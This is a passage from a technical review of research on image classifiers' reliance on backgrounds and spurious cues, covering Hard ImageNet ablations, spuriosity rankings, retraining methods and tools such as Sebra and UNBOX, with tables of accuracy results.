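Part of the contrast between the two datasets comes from object size. If a gazelle fills half the picture, greying it out leaves only the other half as background, while greying out a hockey puck leaves nearly the whole picture.

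Networks did much worse on the emptied ImageNet scenes of Bersch and colleagues, naming the missing object only 13.3% of the time. Still, about a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most closely related to the correct one, nearly nine times as many as chance would produce. So the surroundings in a typical photograph often narrow down the possible classes, but in Hard ImageNet they are often enough to identify the class.

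The transformers keep more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks on both datasets. This is consistent with their lower relative core sensitivity on Salient ImageNet-1M, but they may also be less affected by the strange patch. In the RIVAL10 study, transformers were the least affected by grey backgrounds. Filling the box with background avoids the grey but leaves visible seams.

### The forced choice

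A classifier has to choose one of its classes, and "balance beam" is a sensible guess for a gymnast balancing above a grey rectangle, so it may seem unfair to penalize a network for these answers. Moayeri and colleagues consider this objection and suggest looking at the network's confidence instead. Even if no other class fits better, the network should assign a much lower probability to the original class once the object is gone.

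They therefore averaged the probability of the correct class over the ablated images, and the results closely matched those for accuracy. Confidence fell much less on Hard ImageNet than on the RIVAL10 photographs. This partly answers the objection, because a network that was guessing could have spread its probability over many classes. But it still could not give every class a probability of zero, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

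The test also can't show whether a network uses the object when it is present. A network that recognises both skis and snow could predict "ski" with or without the skis in the image, so high accuracy after removal shows only that the surroundings are sufficient.

### Noise and heatmaps

Adding noise to an otherwise complete photograph is one such test. As in the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues calculated relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which is negative if noise in the background does more harm than noise on the object. They also measured how much GradCAM heatmaps overlap with the object masks. These are the results for the four additional networks, with noise of standard deviation 0.25:

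| Network | RFS, Hard ImageNet | RFS, RIVAL20 | Overlap (IoU), Hard ImageNet | Overlap (IoU), RIVAL20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | −0.01 | 0.44 | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| ConViT | −0.12 | 0.31 | 22.4% | 35.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.26 | 0.40 | 18.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG16 | −0.53 | 0.80 | 16.8% | 30.1% |

All four are more sensitive to the object on RIVAL20 and to the background on Hard ImageNet. But object size also affects this comparison. If a puck covers 2% of the picture, equal noise per pixel puts about seven times as much total noise (in the ℓ₂ norm) on the background as on the puck.

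Moayeri and colleagues therefore ran a version with equal total noise in the object and the background. This has the opposite bias, since each pixel of the puck then gets about seven times as much noise as a background pixel. RFS was still clearly lower on Hard ImageNet in most cases, except that the two datasets gave similar scores when weak noise was used on networks with a retrained last layer. Object size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although it probably makes some of the negative values in the table more extreme.

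VGG16 has the highest RFS of the four models on RIVAL20 and the lowest on Hard ImageNet, so a ranking of models on typical photographs may not hold for photographs with strong spurious cues. RFS and ablation also give conflicting results on Hard ImageNet. The transformers have higher RFS than the convolutional networks, which suggests they depend less on the surroundings, but they keep more of their accuracy when the object is removed, which suggests they depend more on them. Both results could come from the transformers' general tolerance of disturbed images, which limits the damage from both a noisy background and a grey patch.

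The heatmaps are harder to interpret. Overlap is lower on Hard ImageNet for every network, and in some of the worst cases the heatmaps highlight plausible cues, such as the gymnast, the dogs, the hockey stick and the ice. But small objects tend to produce low overlap anyway. In a ResNet-50, each cell of the heatmap's original grid covers about 2% of the picture. If a heatmap covers 16% of the picture and includes all of an object that covers 4%, the IoU is only 25%.

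The heatmap method hardly seems to work for Swin. On RIVAL20, Swin's heatmaps overlap with the object by just 6.6%, although its accuracy falls from 87.0% to between 18.5% and 30.1% without the object. Swin clearly uses the objects in these photographs, and the heatmaps miss them. Swin's low overlap on Hard ImageNet is therefore not evidence that it depends on backgrounds.

### Small objects away from the centre

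The size and position of these objects may explain why the robust network learned only their surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues compared the masks with those of RIVAL10 and found that Hard ImageNet's objects are much smaller and less centred. Hockey pucks and swimming caps are small. Skis and space bars are long and thin, so a square picture of one contains a lot of background. Snorkels and balance beams usually appear with something much larger, such as a swimmer or a gymnast.

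Before a network classifies a photograph, a program usually resizes it and cuts out the central square. Commonly, the shorter side is resized to 256 pixels and the square measures 224 by 224 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph then loses about a sixth of its width from each side. Cropping normally helps because it removes background, so the object fills more of the picture. In RIVAL10, the crop removed at most a quarter of any object.

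In Hard ImageNet, the crop enlarges the objects' share of the picture only slightly, and it often cuts off large parts of them or removes them completely. When the object is gone, a network can classify the image correctly only from the surroundings, and ablating the object changes nothing. Some of the accuracy that remains in the ablation test may therefore come from images in which the object was already missing.

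Cropping also affects what networks learn. If cropping removes the snorkel from a training image labelled "snorkel" and leaves only a face and water, a network can reduce its error only by associating the face or the water with the label. The test uses a central crop, while training crops usually vary from one pass to the next, but small objects near the edge will often fall outside the training crops too.

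Size and position do not explain every class. Howler monkeys and baseball players are relatively large and central, but Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the surroundings in these images are unusually easy to recognise, with dense foliage around the monkeys and uniform areas of grass and dirt around the players. Patios take up plenty of space but often contain furniture, which may be easier to recognise than the patio.

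All of this comes from comparing 15 classes with 20 others, and the two groups differ in many ways besides object size. Testing the explanation properly requires changing an object's size while keeping its class and background the same, as later researchers have done.

### Retraining the last layer

Moayeri and colleagues also tried to reduce the reliance on surroundings with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps a network's features fixed and replaces only its last layer with a new linear layer trained on balanced data. DFR assumes that the network has learned useful core features but gives them too little weight. If half the photographs of skis contain no snow, snow becomes a less reliable sign of the class, and the new layer should give it less weight.

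To balance the data, they ranked each class's training images by how strongly its five spurious features were present, and used the top 100 and the bottom 100. They compared this with ordinary training of a new last layer and with Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), which adds noise outside the object and penalises sensitivity there. All versions had to distinguish only the 15 classes, so guessing would give 6.7%. Accuracies and overlap are in per cent, and RFS is for noise of standard deviation 0.25:

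| Network | Training of last layer | Intact | Object grey | Box grey | Box filled | RFS | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Ordinary | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 | −0.19 | 20.9 |
| DeiT | CoRM | 96.4 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 0.02 | 21.6 |
| DeiT | DFR | 96.7 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 | −0.20 | 21.6 |
| DeiT | Both | 96.5 | 82.4 | 77.0 | 77.8 | −0.10 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 67.4 | −0.18 | 18.4 |
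| ResNet-50 | CoRM | 92.9 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 68.3 | −0.08 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-50 | DFR | 94.4 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 66.7 | −0.27 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Both | 91.3 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 63.9 | −0.23 | 20.4 |

The figures are less encouraging than Moayeri and colleagues' conclusion that the methods can considerably reduce reliance on spurious features. The clearest improvement is from DFR on the DeiT, which lowers accuracy without the object by about 3 points (only 22 or 23 of the 750 test images) and hardly affects accuracy on intact images. On the ResNet-50, DFR makes RFS worse.

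Combining both methods seems to help the ResNet-50 most, lowering its accuracy under ablation by 3 to 6 points. However, its accuracy on intact images also falls by 3 points. With the object greyed out, accuracy is 18.7 points lower than on intact images, almost the same as the 18.3-point drop after ordinary training. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore a general loss of accuracy.

The modest results may partly reflect the choice of classes. DFR can only reweight features that the network already has, and for these classes the robust network's most important features all missed the object. Standard networks may have more object features to reweight. Bersch and colleagues examined photographs of objects on unfamiliar backgrounds that a vision transformer had misclassified, and found that in some of them, many patches still indicated the correct object. They used this information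 to re-rank the candidate classes, which raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they had analysed. This suggests that networks sometimes detect an object without using it in their final answer, but the evidence comes from typical ImageNet classes, not these 15.

*Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) describes another option, LateTVG, which alters a network's internal features during self-supervised training. When the last layer was trained on the balanced images, LateTVG lowered accuracy on Hard ImageNet under all three kinds of ablation, at every setting tried. A network that relies less on backgrounds would be less accurate without the object, but so would a network that is worse in general. The drop therefore counts as progress only to the extent that accuracy on intact images is preserved.

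### Changing size and position directly

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested the size and position explanation on all of ImageNet. They first gave each class two scores, calculated from the rectangles that people had drawn around the objects:

size score = average of (h · w) / (H · W)

centre score = average of 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|)

Here h and w are the height and width of the object's box, H and W are those of the image, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the centres of the box and the image. On average, a box fills about half the image and lies near its centre. "Balance beam" has the lowest size score of all the classes, and "volleyball" has the lowest centre score. Both classes are in Hard ImageNet.

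Fatima and colleagues then erased the objects, filled the holes with generated background and measured how often a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, still named the right class. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes with small objects away from the centre, but the correlation was weak. They expected a weak correlation because classes also differ in how hard their objects are to recognise.

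Their synthetic dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, separates the possible causes. They cut out the contents of each object's box and pasted them into an emptied scene of 224 × 224 pixels. The pasted object measures 56 × 56, 84 × 84 or 112 × 112 pixels, which is about 6%, 14% or 25% of the picture. It sits in the centre or the top right corner, and the background comes from the same image or a different one. This gives 12 combinations, each with 50 test images per class.

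They tested five networks. ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 are convolutional, CoAtNet combines convolution with transformer layers, and Hiera and MViTv2 are transformers. Hiera also had self-supervised training with MAE. These are their accuracies in per cent for the smallest and largest objects:

| Network | Object size (pixels) | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
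|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 56 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 112 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 56 | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 112 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| CoAtNet | 56 | 40.8 | 35.8 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| CoAtNet | 112 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Hiera | 56 | 49.5 | 34.3 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Hiera | 112 | 74.1 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 37.8 |
| MViTv2 | 56 | 41.4 | 31.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
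| MViTv2 | 112 | 70.5 | 64.9 | 48.0 | 37.8 |

On unaltered ImageNet images, the five networks reach 80 to 86% accuracy. A random background lowers their accuracy by 12 to 27 points when the object is large and central, and by 34 to 45 points when it is small and central. Small objects are harder to recognise on any background, but the drop caused by a wrong background also grows as the object shrinks, as the size explanation predicts. This is much better evidence than the comparison of 15 classes with 20, because the same classes appear at every size.

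Position matters less. When an object stays on its own background, moving it from the centre to the corner lowers accuracy by less than 6 points if the object is large and by 5 to 15 points if it is small. The test used only one corner and no intermediate positions, so it can't show how the effect changes across the picture.

The pasted boxes are rectangular, so they include a little of the original surroundings, which may help a network even when the rest of the background is wrong. Fatima and colleagues also cut out the objects along automatically drawn outlines, and ResNet-50's accuracy for large, central objects on random backgrounds fell from 55.9% to 31.3%. They attribute the poorer results to bad outlines, particularly for small, thin objects such as insects, but the missing surroundings could be another reason.

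Some emptied scenes still contain an unlabelled object of the original class, which makes an object's own background more helpful than it should be. A check with an automatic object detector suggested this is uncommon.

### Backgrounds that suggest another class

A random background may be neutral or strongly suggest the wrong class. Fatima and colleagues therefore made a second version of the dataset with backgrounds from classes that the ConvNeXt often recognised without the object, including snorkel, volleyball, gondola and geyser. They took the objects from nine dog breeds and the box turtle, ten classes that the model rarely recognised without the object.

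With a large object in the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.4% on the object's own background and 35.6% on the misleading one. With a small object in the corner of a misleading background, four of the five networks got every image wrong, and the fifth, ConvNeXt, got 1.0% right.

Using dogs makes the task harder, since a small Maltese may be difficult to tell from a small Shih-Tzu on any background. But difficulty alone can't explain the results for large objects, because all five networks recognised large objects on their own backgrounds better than they recognised objects in the main dataset. A more serious limitation is that each object class has only one background class, so the scores depend on ten pairings, and others could have been easier or harder.

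The main finding has support beyond the tests with pasted rectangles. Bersch and colleagues found a steady decline in all 35 of their models, and it remained after they accounted for the object's size and position. A poorly matched background therefore hurts performance by itself, and small object size makes the harm worse.

### Do existing remedies help with small objects?

Networks are often trained on heavily altered images to make them more robust. Fatima and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with one whose training included erased patches and mixtures of several images. The heavier training raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3% on ordinary ImageNet images, and from 38.6% to 49.1% on small, central objects on their own background. But for large objects in the corner of a random background, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 36.4%. Fatima and colleagues suspect that such methods can emphasise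 spurious features because they alter images without taking those features into account.

Pre-training with CLIP did not solve the problem either. After further training on ImageNet, a CLIP transformer was more accurate than the plain ResNet-50 when objects appeared on their own backgrounds, but only about as accurate on random backgrounds (46.4% versus 46.6% for large, central objects). This is weak evidence about zero-shot CLIP, because the network could have learned ImageNet's background cues during the additional training.

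They also trained a ResNet-50 on images from Hard-Spurious-ImageNet itself. Four-fifths of the training images were easy, with medium-sized or large objects on their own backgrounds. The rest came from the more difficult combinations. In the hard test group, the objects are small or medium-sized and the background is random. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with DFR and with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a network, adds extra copies of the images it got wrong and trains again. The last row of the table comes from a separate run of ordinary fine-tuning with equal numbers of images from all 12 combinations, averaged here over the same groups:

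| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, balanced images | 75.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes by far the largest difference. DFR adds 2 points in the hard group and loses 2 in the easy one, while Just Train Twice does worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all three groups. DFR also does worse when the underlying network was fine-tuned for more than 20 passes. Fatima and colleagues conclude that current methods fail because they ignore size and position. Their own results suggest that training the whole network on enough small objects with varied backgrounds would be a simple remedy.

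However, the training and test images are artificial in the same way. A network could learn to detect the pasted rectangle and classify its contents, which would work very well in this test but not at all on a photograph of a skier, which has no pasted rectangle. Testing on Hard ImageNet's unedited photographs, where the objects are already small, could show whether the improvement carries over.

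Another approach is to enlarge the object at the time of the test. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, use an object detector that proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class. A classifier then names the contents of each box. The method keeps the box with the highest product of w, the detector's score for how object-like it is, and p, the classifier's confidence. It uses the answer for that box if

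w · p > w₁ · p_full

where w₁ is the highest detector score in the image and p_full is the classifier's confidence for the whole image. Otherwise it uses the answer for the whole image. In one of their examples, CLIP took an apple for a tennis ball when it saw the entire picture, with 89% confidence, but recognised the apple in the crop with 99%.

Using only the crops improved accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds and reduced it on ordinary ones. Combining the crops with the full images restored the lost accuracy. Unlike DFR, the method needs no balanced training data. It should work well for images of distant skiers, but the detector has to find the ski first, and it may not propose a space bar separately from the keyboard.

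Janouskova and colleagues keep the full image because they don't think every link between an object and its background should be treated as harmful. They cite an earlier ImageNet experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds recognised nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong. The standard crop sometimes removes the object from a Hard ImageNet image altogether, and a network that ignored the surroundings would then have no information for classifying it.

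## Spuriosity rankings: comparing 89 models on unaltered images

Noise, grey patches and pasted objects produce images unlike those a network was trained on, and networks differ in how well they handle such images. It is therefore hard to tell from these tests how much a model relies on the background.

*Spuriosity Rankings*, which Moayeri, Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, avoids this problem by using unaltered photographs. Some of ImageNet's otters are swimming and others are on land, so sorting the existing photographs provides the comparison that the noise tests are meant to create. To sort them, the researchers reused the 630 class-feature pairs that crowd workers had labelled spurious for Salient ImageNet-1M.

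### Sorting the photographs

Spuriosity is the average strength of a class's spurious features in an image, compared with other images of the same class:

s_k(x) = (1/|S_k|) Σ_(j ∈ S_k) (φ_j(x) − μ_kj) / σ_kj

S_k is the set of spurious features for class k, and φ_j(x) is the activation of feature j on image x in the robust ResNet-50 that supplied the labels. μ_kj and σ_kj are the mean and standard deviation of this activation over the images in class k.

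Suppose "otter" had two spurious features, water and reeds. Water has a mean activation of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and reeds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With invented activations, two photographs would score as follows:

| Photograph | Water | Reeds | Water, standardised | Reeds, standardised | Spuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter swimming | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
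| Otter on a bank | 0.4 | 0.6 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

Without the standardisation, water would count about twice as much as reeds because its activation varies twice as much. The average also lets one cue partly make up for another, so the otter on the bank, which has reeds behind it, ranks above an otter on bare rock.

A spuriosity of zero means that an image is typical for its class, so the cue may still be present. If nine out of ten otter photographs show the animal swimming, the average one contains plenty of water. In a class where nearly every photograph contains the cue, even the lowest-ranked images may contain some of it, and the two ends of the ranking will hardly differ. Accuracy could then be similar at both ends even if every model depended on the cue completely.

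The ranking also has the same gaps as the labels. Only 357 classes have a ranking, and cues the labelling missed, such as the bird feeder for "hummingbird", do not directly affect the order.

Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, tested how well spuriosity rankings sort images in datasets where the spurious cues are known. In UrbanCars, the task is to recognise the type of car, and the spurious cues are the background and a second object. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise an emotion, and the spurious cues are age and gender. Images where both cues match the class should come first, and images where neither does should come last. They measured agreement with this order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. Spuriosity rankings scored 0.40 on UrbanCars and 0.38 on CelebA.

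These scores are modest. Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that a background consists of lighting, sky, terrain and other elements that activate different neural features, so a ranking that uses a few features picks up only some of these elements. They were comparing the method with their own, which did better, and neither dataset has ImageNet's variety of classes. But the explanation also applies to ImageNet, where the scenery behind an animal is at least as complex.

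### The spurious gap

For each class, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on the images with the highest spuriosity, H_k, and on those with the lowest, L_k:

gap_k = accuracy on H_k − accuracy on L_k

If a model recognises 92% of the high-spuriosity otters and 74% of the low-spuriosity ones, its spurious gap for "otter" is 18 percentage points. Averaging these gaps over classes gives the model's overall spurious gap.

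A model's tolerance of noise no longer affects the result, but its general accuracy does. A model with error rates of 2% on high-spuriosity images and 6% on low-spuriosity images has a spurious gap of 4 points, while one with error rates of 10% and 30% has a gap of 20. Both models' error rates triple on the low-spuriosity images. They would score alike on the noise tests' sensitivity ratios, but the spurious gap makes the more accurate model look much less dependent on the cue.

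Sorting also lacks one advantage of adding noise, where the images with and without noise show the same animal in the same pose. If otters on land are harder to see, the gap includes that effect too. Because the two kinds of test have different weaknesses, a result that holds in both is much more convincing than a result from either alone.

### Which models have the largest gaps

The 89 models cover a wide range of designs and training methods. Even the most accurate of them did worse on ordinary photographs with weak spurious cues, so the reliance on surroundings in the earlier results is not just an artefact of noise or grey patches.

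The study's introduction names CLIP and adversarially trained models as the two extremes, which is hard to reconcile with the noise tests, where both did badly. CLIP's ViT-B/32 had the lowest relative core sensitivity of 42 models on Salient ImageNet-1M, and the robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity on RIVAL10. If the two groups are at opposite ends on unaltered photographs, one of them must do far better on those than it did under noise.

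That group is probably CLIP, and the models with the large gaps are probably the adversarially trained ones. One reason to think so is that other evidence against adversarial training, such as larger accuracy losses on swapped backgrounds, does not depend on noise. In *Explicit Tradeoffs*, Moayeri and colleagues also simulated a regression problem with two core and three spurious features. As they raised the attacker's ℓ₂ budget, the trained model put more of its weight on the spurious features. When they broke the spurious correlations in the test data, performance fell more for a model with access to all five features than for one restricted to the core features.

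The sorting method may add to the effect. It uses the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and other adversarially trained networks are likely to have learned similar features. Photographs in which those features are weak would then be particularly hard for these networks. Lower general accuracy also leaves more room for a gap.

Zero-shot CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labels, so it had less opportunity to learn associations specific to that dataset. It could still depend on surroundings in other ways, and the noise tests suggest that it does. An otter photograph that lacks ImageNet's usual cues for "otter" may contain other cues that CLIP has learned from its own data.

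### Differences between classes

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues found that spurious gaps vary 3.1 times as much across classes as across models. The gaps are also highly correlated between models, so a class with a large gap in one model tends to have a large gap in the others. For example, if a ResNet does badly on otters out of water, a transformer probably will too.

A single average per model hides most of this variation. Someone who needs a classifier for a few classes would learn more from the gaps for those classes than from a ranking of models. The researchers found that the reliability of features also varies by class, with spurious features less reliable than core features in general but more reliable for certain classes.

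Part of the factor of 3.1 may come from chance. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each end of a ranking can have at most 25 images. At around 80% accuracy, the gap between two groups of 25 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which shrinks to about 0.6 points when averaged over 357 classes. Gaps for single classes would therefore vary more than model averages even if all classes were equally affected.

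Using many models does not remove this error, because they all classify the same photographs. If the low-spuriosity otters happen to include several blurred pictures, every model will do badly on them and the models' gaps will agree. One could test for this by measuring one model's gaps on half the photographs and another's on the rest. If the gaps still correlated, the agreement would have to come from the classes themselves.

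### Training data or training method

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data influences its bias far more than its training method does. The comparison directly supports only the half of this conclusion about method. Models with different designs and training methods have similar gaps for the same classes, so the method has little influence on which classes are affected.

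It is weaker evidence that the data is responsible. Many of the models were trained on ImageNet, so the data hardly varies across much of the comparison, which makes its effect hard to estimate. Classes differ in their photographs, but they also differ in how small their objects are and how easily they are confused with other classes. A large gap for "otter" in every model could arise because otters on land look like other animals, and changing the training set wouldn't change that.

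The most direct comparison would be to train the same network with the same method on two image collections, one with most otters in water and one with otters in many settings. Comparing CLIP with a supervised ResNet doesn't do this because the two differ in both data and training. Neuhaus and colleagues found that spurious features heavily influence all models trained only on the standard version of ImageNet, which fits the conclusion but isn't that direct comparison either.

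Better support comes from experiments that changed the training images but kept the same network. For example, Fatima and colleagues, and later Roder and Schweighofer, varied the backgrounds. Accuracy on unusual backgrounds rose sharply in both cases, so data can have a very large effect. These results do not show that the training method has little effect. Adversarial training, for example, appears to increase reliance on backgrounds even with the same data.

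The conclusion is therefore plausible, but the comparison of 89 models is not enough on its own to support it. The comparison does show that choosing a different ImageNet model is unlikely to help much with a class whose gap is large in all 89.

### Negative gaps and mislabelled images

For some classes, models are more accurate when the spurious cues are weak. This seems odd, because workers examined these features precisely because they raise the class's score. But a feature can raise the score of another class even more. The difference between the scores of classes k and l changes with the activation of feature j as follows:

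change in (f_k − f_l) = (w_kj − w_lj) · change in φ_j

Suppose the water feature has a weight of 0.3 for "otter" and 0.8 for "lakeshore". If its activation rises by 2.0, the "otter" score rises by 0.6 and the "lakeshore" score by 1.6. "Otter" then leads "lakeshore" by 1.0 less than before, even though the water feature raised its score.

A negative gap therefore means that the cue points more strongly to a different class, not that the model ignores the cue. Averaging over classes can hide this reliance, since a gap of −15 points for one class cancels out a gap of +15 for another, and the model might depend heavily on surroundings in both. Averaging the absolute gaps would avoid this cancellation, although random errors would inflate the result.

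Negative gaps also helped Moayeri, Wang and colleagues find mislabelled images. If a photograph of an empty lake were mislabelled "otter", it would rank near the top of that class for spuriosity because it shows a lot of water. A network that correctly answered "lakeshore" would be marked wrong. Several such photographs could make accuracy lower on high-spuriosity images than on low-spuriosity ones.

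Anyone who wants to correct ImageNet's labels can start with these photographs. The labelling errors also complicate the comparison of models, because a wrong label lowers the score of any model that recognises what is actually in the picture and raises the score of one that has learned to reproduce the mistake. Since all the models are scored against the same labels, these errors are another reason their gaps for a class might agree.

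### Retraining the classification head

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues also use the rankings to reduce the gaps with little computation. They retrain only a network's last layer, the classification head, on low-spuriosity images. When the otters in these images are on land, a large weight on water does not help to identify the class, so retraining does not favour keeping it. Water remains useful for identifying "lakeshore", because it is a core feature of that class and stays in the training images.

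They report that this can remove a model's bias with little loss of accuracy. In an earlier version of the study, the new heads also did better on ObjectNet and on collections of drawings and other artistic renderings than their ordinary accuracy would predict. This is evidence that the method does more than narrow the gap on the images used to define that gap.

The method differs from the retraining in *Hard ImageNet*, which used both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked images. In a set with only the lowest-ranked otters, water is rarer among otters than usual, and the head could learn to treat it as evidence against the class. That would also reduce the gap, and could even make it negative, but the head would still depend on water, in a new way. Any loss of accuracy on swimming otters would be a warning sign of this.

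The retraining in *Hard ImageNet* had only a small effect, perhaps because the networks had few object features for those 15 classes. For a class like "otter", a network probably has features for the animal's face and fur, so increasing their weights is more likely to work.

### Ranking images without human labels

Human labelling is a small part of the work for ImageNet, but someone has to repeat it for each new dataset. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues reduced this work for Waterbirds and CelebA by keeping the robust ImageNet network and training only a new linear layer on each dataset. The layer's weights show which of the existing features matter for the new classes, so a person needs to inspect only those. They found the racial differences in CelebA's hair-colour classes this way.

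Azizmalayeri, Abbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Rankings for Free*, ranked images with no person involved. They used OWL-ViT, an object detector that searches a photograph for anything a user names in words. The lower the detector's confidence that a photograph contains a sloth, for example, the higher the image's spuriosity rank. Confidence may be low because the sloth is hard to see among branches.

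This ranking measures how visible the object is, not how strong the spurious cues are. A sloth in full view on a branch would get a low rank even though the branch is as prominent as the animal. A hidden sloth would get a high rank, and a classifier that failed to recognise it would have a negative spurious gap for reasons unrelated to branches. The method is therefore better suited to choosing training images than to comparing models.

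Even for training, the results were mixed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained new heads for a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT on 100 images per class from different parts of the ranking. Heads trained on the lowest-ranked images had steadier accuracy across the ranking, similar to what Moayeri, Wang and colleagues had found, and did best on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. But heads trained on the highest-ranked images were more robust to noise, whether on the object or in the background. If training on clearly visible objects had mainly reduced reliance on the background, one would expect the opposite result for background noise.

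Sebra, a method by Kappiyath and colleagues, ranks training images by the order in which a network learns them, giving a high spuriosity rank to those learned early. In their example, cows usually appear on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night, so a network first learns to tell them apart by the background. Once the network's confidence in an image's correct class passes a threshold, Sebra ranks the image and removes it from training. To classify the remaining images, the network has to use other cues, such as the lighting, and eventually the animals themselves.

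This order reached a Kendall's tau of 0.85 on UrbanCars and 0.69 on CelebA, about twice the scores of the human-labelled rankings. When Kappiyath and colleagues recorded the order of learning in ordinary training, which keeps the learned images, tau on UrbanCars was only 0.12. Removing those images raised it to 0.79, and also giving more weight to the easier of the remaining images raised it to 0.85.

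Sebra relies on the assumption that images with stronger spurious cues are easier to learn. This holds in datasets built around a misleading cue, but an ImageNet photograph can also be difficult because it is dark or the animal is tiny. Using such a ranking to measure spurious gaps would be close to circular, since images that are hard for one network to learn are likely to be hard for others too. The ranking also doesn't identify the cue, so a person still has to look at both ends and work out what distinguishes them.

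Other methods still use named cues but detect them automatically. *SpurLens* (2025) used an object detector, and the resulting gaps correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.988) with gaps based on human annotations for 20 pairs of objects and cues. For image search, where there are no class labels to score against, *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares how often things appear in captions of a model's top results with how often they appear in captions of the whole collection.

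### Describing a classifier's cues in words

All rankings based on neural features need access to a network's internals, but many commercial classifiers return only probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) shows that these probabilities can be enough to find out what a class responds to. The method searches for words that describe pictures to which the classifier gives a high probability for the chosen class.

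It starts with a text such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the text into a picture, and the classifier returns its probability s_t for the class. UNBOX compares this with a running average of earlier probabilities:

T_t = s_t − s̄_(t−1)

The sign of T_t shows whether the last change to the text helped. The distance of s_t from a target value determines whether the next change should be large or small. One language model uses this information to suggest a change, and another rewrites the text. The loop runs for up to 1,000 steps but stops early if the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the class.

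As it runs, UNBOX also generates pictures from individual words in the successful texts, one word per picture, and keeps the five words whose pictures get the highest probabilities. This step is important for finding spurious cues because a picture generated from "snorkel" will probably also contain water, so a high probability doesn't show which of the two the classifier responded to. If a picture generated from "water" gets a high probability for "snorkel", it is much clearer that the classifier responded to the water, provided the generator didn't add a snorkel.

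Carnemolla and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on 30 ImageNet classes, half of which have strong spurious cues according to Salient ImageNet. Water, waves and marine animals often triggered the ResNet's "snorkel" class. The ViT's "space bar" class responded to scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible. Both classes are in Hard ImageNet, so their method found similar cues without using the crowd workers' labels or the robust network's features.

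The numerical scores are harder to interpret. The similarity between UNBOX's five words and the name of the class was 0.64 for the ResNet and 0.49 for the ViT, on a scale where random words scored 0.03. CLIPDissect, which needs a network's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 for the ResNet and 0.27 for the ViT. But a classifier that recognises snorkels by water should produce words about water, which are less similar to the name "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a bias in the classifier. A low score therefore doesn't show whether UNBOX found a spurious cue or failed to find the object.

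Waterbirds provides a better test because its spurious cue is known. UNBOX started from "a picture of a bird", used a second model to describe the successful pictures, and found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used such words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained a classifier to do well on the worst group. Its accuracy on that group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. For this dataset, the words were nearly as useful as human labels, although the retraining itself needed the original images.

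UNBOX works less well for cues that are hard to name. One example is the class "howler monkey", whose photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Changing the words hardly affected the classifier's probability, so the search had little to guide it. Crowd workers did not need a precise name for foliage, because a heatmap showed them where it was.

The method is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a class that uses all 1,000 steps takes just over four hours. At that rate, all of ImageNet would take almost six months, though early stopping would shorten this. Answers in the original crowd study cost 10 cents each, or about $2,500 for five answers on each of the 5,000 pairs.

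A list of words also doesn't settle which cues are spurious. UNBOX can find that huskies, snow and a sled all activate "dog sled", but someone has to decide whether the dogs are part of a dog sled. A language model could be used to label the cues instead, and its labels for water and snorkels would probably match most people's. But people may disagree about the dogs, or about the chairs on a patio, and the choice of label changes which images count as low in spuriosity and how large a model's gap appears to be.

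## Spurious ImageNet: images that show the cue without the object

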